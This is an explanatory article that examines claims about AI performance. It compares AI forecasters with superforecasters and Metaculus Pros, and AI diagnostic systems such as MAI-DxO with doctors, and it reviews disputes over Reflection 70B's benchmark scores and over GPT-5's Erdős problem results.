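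Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where models have an advantage because they can process large amounts of data quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on this second half, which no named system had done before. The institute tested for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41, so the data give no good reason to believe that either is better. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

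### The two-year-old baseline

Replying for Good Judgment, Hatch pointed out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and that today's models answer entirely different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute confirmed both points. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. The company has a commercial interest, but its description of the baseline is largely accurate. The baseline consists of 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024.

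A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post had made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the combined forecast of many superforecasters. Both complaints have some merit, because the human forecasts came from a crowd of experts, which is harder to beat than one expert, but the crowd wasn't a team that could share information.

Whether the different questions matter depends on how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's own Brier score. Dominus (2026), a forum writer, worked through the data in *The Copier Line*. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. The 95% confidence intervals for those margins are 0.0016 to 0.0354 for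 the superforecasters and 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

This adjustment is fair if beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters beat the market by more when it is uncertain, but that correcting for this would change the superforecasters' margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The mix of easy and hard questions therefore doesn't seem to have biased the comparison. Nobody can tell from these data whether markets have become harder to beat since 2024. If trading by bots has made prices more accurate since then, the old baseline would favor the humans.

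Good Judgment also raised the problem of models copying market prices. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus's figures show that most of the apparent skill of ForecastBench's own test models came from the market price. On ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% earns 50 points, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

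Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer. A fairer comparison uses the price they were shown, and 75% of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

Copying market prices can't fully explain Cassi's result, because even a forecaster who copied the newer price would have earned 72.3 points, while Cassi earned 76.6. The superforecasters, who earned 75.6, had also seen market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Taken alone, Cassi's lead over the market is unlikely to be chance, but neither Cassi nor the superforecasters meet the stricter threshold that Dominus sets to allow for testing 527 entries at once.

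Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast can't show that such certainty was justified. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, where 0 is perfect. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible result.

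### Contests on the same questions

Hatch called for a contest in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules. Metaculus has run a similar contest between its Pros and bots since 2024. In the spring of 2026, ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for its team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot selected.

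The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what happened. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 66% and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
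|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

These results support the sceptics of 2024. In the same quarter that the Center for AI Safety announced superhuman forecasting, a team of the best bots in the tournament lost clearly to the Pros, and a year later bots were doing no better. The gap had nearly closed by the spring of 2026, but the spring analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), didn't appear until September. In July, Good Judgment could therefore still cite Metaculus for the claim that Pros led "by a large margin".

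In the latest results, published on 1 December, the Pros led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ in skill, because the interval includes a modest lead for either side. Among individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

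The bots in these teams are specialised systems. In spring, the best of Metaculus's own simple bots used GPT-5.1 with one prompt and a news search, and it came 18th out of 173. A post claiming that "ChatGPT forecasts as well as the professionals" would have been wrong about that season, even though a team of bots built on similar models nearly matched the professionals.

Some former sceptics have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were close, and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. He now works with Preseen, which gives him an interest in the new view, but the standings don't depend on his opinion. In November, Alexander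 (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions.

There is good evidence that the best specialised systems equal Pros and superforecasters on short-term questions about public events. The evidence that they beat either group is weaker, because no AI lead is large enough to rule out chance. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan could therefore still be right in predicting that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much of the outcome is unpredictable. The trend so far can't settle this, since bots would catch up with people whether or not their progress was about to level off.

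The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old human baseline. But de Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the new baseline may partly measure people working with AI. Good Judgment objects that another single round would start going out of date immediately, and would prefer a continuous contest with questions from real decision-makers.

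Those decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another, and AI hasn't been shown to match top human forecasters on such conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's November article, the institute found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for a new benchmark to measure the gap. Human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated what AI can do. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

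## AI diagnosis compared with doctors

A comparison of AI and doctors can be unfair even when both diagnose the same cases, because doctors in a test may have to manage without the reference books, colleagues and specialists they would turn to at work. That was true of a much-quoted Microsoft study. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), published on the company's website on 30 June 2025, reported that its AI system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The figures come from a real experiment, but in later tests with fairer conditions, AI still did better than doctors by a much smaller margin.

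### How the test worked

The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are hard and instructive.

In most earlier tests of this kind, a model read the whole case before answering. Here it started with two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman was in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and that antibiotics had not helped. At each turn, the model could ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, held the full case file and released a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file lacked a test result, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible one, because "not available" would have hinted that the test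 would not help with the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

Each request added to an imaginary bill, which charged $300 for a visit and a US health system's 2023 prices for tests. The bill showed whether a system got its results by ordering as many tests as possible.

A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and graded it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counted as correct, because treatment would have been largely the same. This grader was OpenAI's o3, the model MAI-DxO ran on, so it might have been biased towards answers in its own style. But when Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half of them made by humans, they disagreed with its grade on only five, and in four of those they thought the grade was too low.

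MAI-DxO is a harness rather than a new model. It has one language model play five doctors, who between them keep a ranked list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, object to needless expense and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient had drunk hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the harness, o3 investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

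| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 doctors worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper and made 764 diagnoses, all on the 56 most recent cases. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source.

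### Where "four times" comes from

MAI-DxO's best score of 85.5% is 4.3 times the doctors' 19.9%, and its low-cost setting's 79.9% is 4.0 times as high. The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the 304 cases are a random sample of such cases, the 95% confidence interval for MAI-DxO's best score is about 81% to 89%. The AI was scored on all 304 cases and the doctors on only 56, but this doesn't inflate the AI's lead, because AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Leakage is also unlikely to explain the gap, since most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

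The ratio depends heavily on the doctors' score. If they had solved half the cases, even a perfect system would have been only twice as accurate. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, and MAI-DxO's best score is 2.1 times that.

King and Nori also wrote that MAI-DxO reaches the correct diagnosis more cheaply than physicians do. That is true of the low-cost setting, which cost 19% less than the doctors, but the setting that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as they did.

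The study supports the phrase "four times as accurate" if the sentence also says that the doctors were generalists working alone and from memory on unusually hard written cases. Press reports left out most of those details. Fortune (2025) wrote that the system diagnosed cases four times as accurately as "physicians". It also reported that the system is trained using the standard medical licensing exam, although Nori and colleagues gave instructions to existing models and didn't train any. Knobloch wrote in *On the way to medical superintelligence* that, according to Microsoft, the system can diagnose "patients" four times more accurately than human doctors, although no patients took part in the experiment.

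### The objections, and the researchers' answers

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors were all generalists and could not consult specialists, colleagues or textbooks. Nori and colleagues largely agree, noting that a primary care physician who suspects a complex cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, and that no single doctor could be expected to master every field in the journal's cases. They ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team, but they don't test a team. They call the system's performance "superhuman", but their results support that only in comparison with individual generalists.

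The ban on outside sources had a good reason. The original cases are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the published answer, and some search engines also display AI-generated summaries. But the ban hampered doctors more than the models, even though the models had no reference books either. Doctors learn to look things up, while a language model can recall much of the huge amount of text it learned from.

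The doctors may also have hurried. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A hospital team might spend days on a similar case.

The lack of healthy patients is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the system in a clinic. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a doctor about a sore throat, and ten of them have a dangerous disease. A system recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly suspects the disease in 10% of the other 990. Of its 108 alarms, 99 are false. A test on only the ten seriously ill patients would give this system a score of 90% and show none of the false alarms.

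Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions. They call their measurement of the doctors' performance a "first-order approximation". They think the results still matter for clinicians in remote places, who may have no specialist to ask. A comparison with generalists is reasonable for that setting, though even a remote clinic usually has some reference books.

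### What happened when doctors could look things up

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 that addressed two of the objections. Some doctors could now use textbooks and online references, and the researchers added 325 records from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores for doctors with and without these references.

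| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 points |
| Journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 points |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 points |

If the doctors in the first two rows were equally skilled, the ban on references accounted for 14 points of the 61-point gap, or about a quarter. The critics were therefore right that the ban hurt the doctors, but the AI kept most of its lead when the ban was lifted.

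The emergency cases were more typical, and the doctors did better on them, while MAI-DxO scored about the same as before. This weakens the objection that AI leads only on rare conditions, but it doesn't show how AI and doctors compare on healthy patients. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes the records as coming from emergency admissions, and people admitted to hospital are usually ill. The article also warns that success in a simulation may not carry over to everyday care.

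The comparison still did not include specialists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, notes that specialists or teams from several fields would normally handle the complex cases. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. The 2025 figures fit this, since o3 alone was almost four times as accurate as the doctors.

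Because one paper now contained three ratios, writers could choose between them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, which matches the ratio for doctors with references. The headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) matches only the ratio for doctors without references. "Up to" makes the headline defensible, but readers wouldn't learn from it that doctors with references did much better.

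### Real patients, experienced doctors and blinded graders

In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study in *Science* that tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. According to WRVO (2026), a public radio station, the team graded diagnoses at three points, from triage, when staff decide who needs care first, to hospital admission. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, reports that the study was blinded and compared the model with two attending physicians, fully qualified doctors who are responsible for patients' care.

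Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an AI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. If those percentages come from one diagnosis per patient, the gap is about nine patients, and the 95% intervals are 56% to 77% for the model and 44% to 66% for the doctors. The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, especially since the model and the doctors diagnosed the same patients. The comparison used only two doctors, though, and another pair might have scored several points higher or lower.

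This study is better evidence than Microsoft's that AI can diagnose actual patients. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). But the model worked only from written notes on patients whom doctors had already seen, so it benefited from someone having talked to each patient, examined them and decided what to write down.

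M3 Global Research reports a higher score for the same model, about 80%, but that figure covers the study's clinical reasoning tasks in general, including classic training cases. It would be inaccurate to quote it as the result for emergency patients.

AI also modestly outperformed more experienced doctors in a comparison reported by LabMedica. Five doctors, each with more than ten years of practice, received the same data on 163 difficult cases as DeepRare, an AI system for diagnosing rare diseases. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the doctors. Its score was 1.2 times theirs, the same ratio as in the Boston study.

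*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) addresses the complaint about generalists more directly by comparing an AI system called CaBot with the physicians whom the *New England Journal of Medicine* invited to discuss its cases. Five internal medicine physicians read pairs of differential diagnoses, which are reasoned lists of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. One list in each pair came from CaBot and the other from the journal's discussant, and the graders didn't know which was which.

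The graders identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts, or 26%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 38%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the graders tended to mistake the AI's text for the doctor's. One grader praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the physician's text. On a subset of 22 cases, the graders also rated CaBot higher for the overall quality of its diagnosis, its justifications, its citations and how well it engaged learners.

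This is strong evidence about the quality of the written reasoning, and because the graders were blinded, their opinions of AI can't easily explain the ratings. But the ratings don't measure how often each side was right, since a persuasive discussion can lead to the wrong diagnosis.

HealthDay (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues tested general language models at several stages of a case and found that they were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse on the differential diagnosis. CaBot may have done well on differential diagnosis because it is a specialised system. A model that names the right disease once most of the evidence is in may still be a poor guide at the start, when the doctor has to decide what to test for.

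The way a study counts correct answers can also favour one side. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, seven language models and 22 gastroenterologists with a median of 18.5 years' experience worked on 67 cases with digestive symptoms. On average, the models offered 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per case and the doctors offered 1.4. If a case counts as solved whenever the right disease is anywhere on the list, the models get three to four times as many tries. Comparing only each side's most likely diagnosis avoids this advantage.

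### AI with a doctor

All these studies compare AI with doctors, but a hospital that buys such a system would usually give it to its doctors. A doctor's accuracy with AI depends on how well the doctor can tell when the AI is right, which these comparisons don't measure.

An AI's accuracy when tested alone doesn't show how accurate a doctor using it will be. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor alone diagnoses 50. Both are right about 45 patients, only the AI is right about 35, only the doctor is right about five, and both are wrong about 15. If the doctor always picks the right answer when only one of them has it, the two together get 85 right. If the doctor always picks the wrong answer in those cases, they get 45, fewer than the doctor alone.

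*LungDiag* measured AI both against doctors and with them. LungDiag is an AI system for respiratory diseases, and the researchers compared it with nine respiratory physicians on 110 real health records from three medical centres. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision *P*, the share of diagnoses of a disease that are right, with recall *R*, the share of patients with the disease whom the system or doctor identifies:

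F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the top diagnosis, the best physician scored 0.541 and LungDiag scored 0.745. Physicians who used LungDiag scored 0.834, higher than either alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes as well as accepted its good suggestions. The physicians were specialists working in their own field, so AI's lead over doctors isn't limited to generalists. ChatGPT 4.0 scored only 0.440 on the same records, so one AI system's success can't be credited to AI systems in general.

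Other results for AI assistance are less impressive. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The same site's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) covers a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) which found that language models raise doctors' accuracy, but by far less than the industry's publicity suggests. LungDiag's large gain therefore seems unusual.

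A better diagnosis also doesn't guarantee better treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Two patients with the same disease may need different care because of their other illnesses or because one would rather avoid an operation.

### AI in patients' hands

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom gives it much less information than Microsoft's researchers gave MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO started with a summary written for doctors, and the Gatekeeper answered its questions precisely and in clinical language. MAI-DxO could also order a scan or a biopsy and have the result at once. A person at home can't order these tests, and may forget to mention a medicine, describe a pain badly or not know which detail matters. They also have to decide, with no medical training, whether to believe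 the answer and what to do about it.

In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), 34 ordinary users put 212 real or imagined health concerns to four publicly available language models over a week. Nine board-certified physicians judged the replies and considered about 76% of them accurate.

The 76% is lower than MAI-DxO's 85.5%, but the two figures measure different things. Mingole and colleagues had physicians judge whether replies to everyday questions were accurate, while the Microsoft study counted correct diagnoses of rare and difficult cases. No doctors answered the 212 questions, so there is no doctors' score to compare with the chatbots' 76%. The figure also doesn't measure what users did next. Someone could receive an accurate reply and still misunderstand it, or ignore advice to go to a hospital.

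Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, the researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. The company did not give a start date when it announced the plan in October.

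## Reflection 70B and the Erdős problems: announcements checked by readers

Microsoft's claim about doctors came with a long paper, so critics could study the method. Two other well-known claims began as posts on the social network X, and readers challenged them within days. One was about the test scores of a model called Reflection 70B, which readers could download. The other was that GPT-5 had solved several mathematical problems, which readers could look up in a public list.

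### The scores of Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B. He had built it from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model that Meta lets others download and modify, according to VentureBeat (2024). It was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. Shumer wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" (Davison, *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*). He announced scores including 89.9% on MMLU, the older multiple-choice benchmark, and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

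Reflection 70B was an open-weight model, meaning Shumer published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with a powerful enough computer could download them and run the same tests.

By 7 September, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, had run Reflection 70B on MMLU. The model scored the same as Llama 3 70B and "significantly lower" than Llama 3.1 70B, according to OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of ‘fraud’*. Shumer had started from Llama 3.1, so this would mean his extra training had made the model worse at the test.

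Shumer replied that the upload of the weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had gone wrong. According to The Decoder (2024), he said that the published files mixed several models and that the version on his own servers did better. Retesting the published files could not rule this out. He then gave selected people access to the version on his servers through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. Artificial Analysis repeated its test but still could not reach the announced scores, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*.

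Because access was private, people also asked which model was answering. In the Hugging Face discussion *Report*, the user gileneo said the benchmarks were "not real", and another participant argued that the API was passing questions on to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence included the model's answers to questions about itself and the way it divided text into tokens. Developers divide text differently, so the point at which a token limit cuts off a reply can indicate whose model wrote it. Another user objected that critics could run the published model, but the accusation was about the private server, and the published files can't show what was running there.

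By 9 September, VentureBeat had added a note to its original article saying that outsiders had failed to reproduce the scores. In a later timeline, quoted by OODA Loop, it said it had accepted Shumer's numbers because it lacked the time and resources to run its own tests, and because most companies it covered had been honest so far. Some critics called the model a thin wrapper around Claude and accused Shumer of fraud, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*. On 10 September, Shumer apologised and wrote, "I got ahead of myself".

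### The makers' revised scores

Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had provided the training data, later published an account of what went wrong. VentureBeat reports that he found a bug in the program that scored the answers. The program mishandled replies from an outside service, which raised the scores on the two mathematics tests.

| Benchmark | Task | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
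| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |

The largest change is on MATH, where the score fell 8.9 points. The revised scores also contradict the claim that Reflection beat GPT-4o on every test. OpenAI had reported 76.6% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval for GPT-4o, both higher than Reflection's revised scores, though the companies may not have tested their models in the same way.

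These are still the makers' own measurements. The revised MMLU score is higher than the announced one, whereas Artificial Analysis had put the published model below Llama 3.1 70B, so the bug explains the mathematics scores but not the disagreement over MMLU. Chaudhary released files from the project so that others could check his results, and Shumer was still trying to reproduce the scores himself. According to a machine-written video summary on Summiz, a weak source, Shumer retrained the model and got lower scores than he had first announced.

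Chaudhary acknowledged that some of the odd behaviour, such as replies that seemed to refer to Claude, was reproducible, but he denied that anyone had used Claude. He said that the API ran on Glaive's computers and Shumer had no access to the code or servers. If so, Shumer couldn't have switched the models himself, but readers have only Chaudhary's word for what was on those servers. The failed tests are good evidence that the published model didn't perform as announced, but much weaker evidence of fraud, because a bad upload or a scoring bug can also produce wrong numbers.

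Outsiders can test most leading models only through an API. Epoch AI does this with GPQA Diamond and compares its results with the scores that developers report. Readers can also save copies of an announcement and look for changes. Fortune (2026) did so in September 2026, when OpenAI announced its model Astra. In OpenAI's table, one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for the press and 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal. The saved copies show that the numbers changed, but a reader would have to rerun the tests to find out which ones were right.

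### What "open" meant

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters and sometimes offered small cash prizes for solutions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website and labelling each one "open" or "solved".

In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on X about GPT-5's help with Erdős Problem 339. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, followed up with ten problems that were "listed as open" and eleven on which the model had made partial progress. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil gave the same count of ten, but wrote "previously unsolved" where Sellke had written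 "listed as open".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that his site listed a problem as open if "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted by TechCrunch (2025)). GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the ten problems. The word "found" had made the mistake easier because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up.

According to the AI critic Marcus, about 100,000 people viewed Bubeck's post, but mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Bubeck acknowledged the next day that "only solutions in the literature were found", and Weil deleted his post. The correction was fast because Bloom knew what his own label meant and the solutions were in papers that anyone could open, so no one had to run an experiment.

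Some of the corrections were inaccurate too. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", which suggests an honest misreading more than the word he actually used. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", which makes a hard search sound trivial.

### Why the search was useful

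*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a paper linked to OpenAI that appeared the following month, explains why these solutions were hard to find. Bloom's numbers date only from early 2024, so nobody can find an older solution by searching for "Problem 339". Mathematicians usually follow long chains of references or try to guess the right search phrase. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem 339 and many others in a 100-page paper that roughly 700 later works cite. Someone searching by hand might have to go through hundreds of these works, most of them about something else.

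According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 could search for the statement of the problem itself and find relevant work in another field, where authors may use different words for the same idea. The researchers ran many of these searches in parallel and had GPT-5 filter the results.

People already knew that Bloom's list marked some solved problems as "open". According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the status of 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and in some of those cases people had only rediscovered or verified an old proof. Finding such a proof saves mathematicians from working on a problem that has already been solved. Bloom saw value in what GPT-5 had done, but wrote that there was "no need to describe it as something it's not", as quoted by Futurism.

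### From old solutions to new ones

Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

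By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time, nobody found an earlier solution. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures labelled "open". Its model Gemini had helped solve four of them and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The paper listed the two groups separately, and adding them together to claim that AI had solved 13 open problems would have repeated Weil's mistake. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems (about 2.5%) without human help, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

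On 20 May, OpenAI announced a much more important result. One of its unreleased models had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". The criticism of October 2025 was right about GPT-5's ten problems, but it is out of date as evidence that AI can only look up old solutions.

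### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released far more results on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

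A headline about this release could use any of several numbers. OpenAI released 722 papers, but several papers can deal with one problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 234, and another 27% as solved in special cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed giving the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved about 6% of them. Leech and colleagues add that the solved problems include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking.

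Many of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. Leech and colleagues report 42%, but they count only complete proofs. Xena also mentions 290 theorems with code. Since 45% of 722 papers would be about 325, papers and theorems are evidently different units here too.

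None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The company promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people usually have a computer do it. Once Lean accepts a proof, readers no longer have to trust whoever wrote it, whether a professor or a language model.

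They do have to make sure that the code proves the theorem in question. Xena illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement all the same. It would reject any attempted proof, which in this case would expose the mistake. A more dangerous mistake is one that makes the statement easier to prove. For example, if a theorem is about numbers with two properties that no number can have at once, it is true for trivial reasons, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

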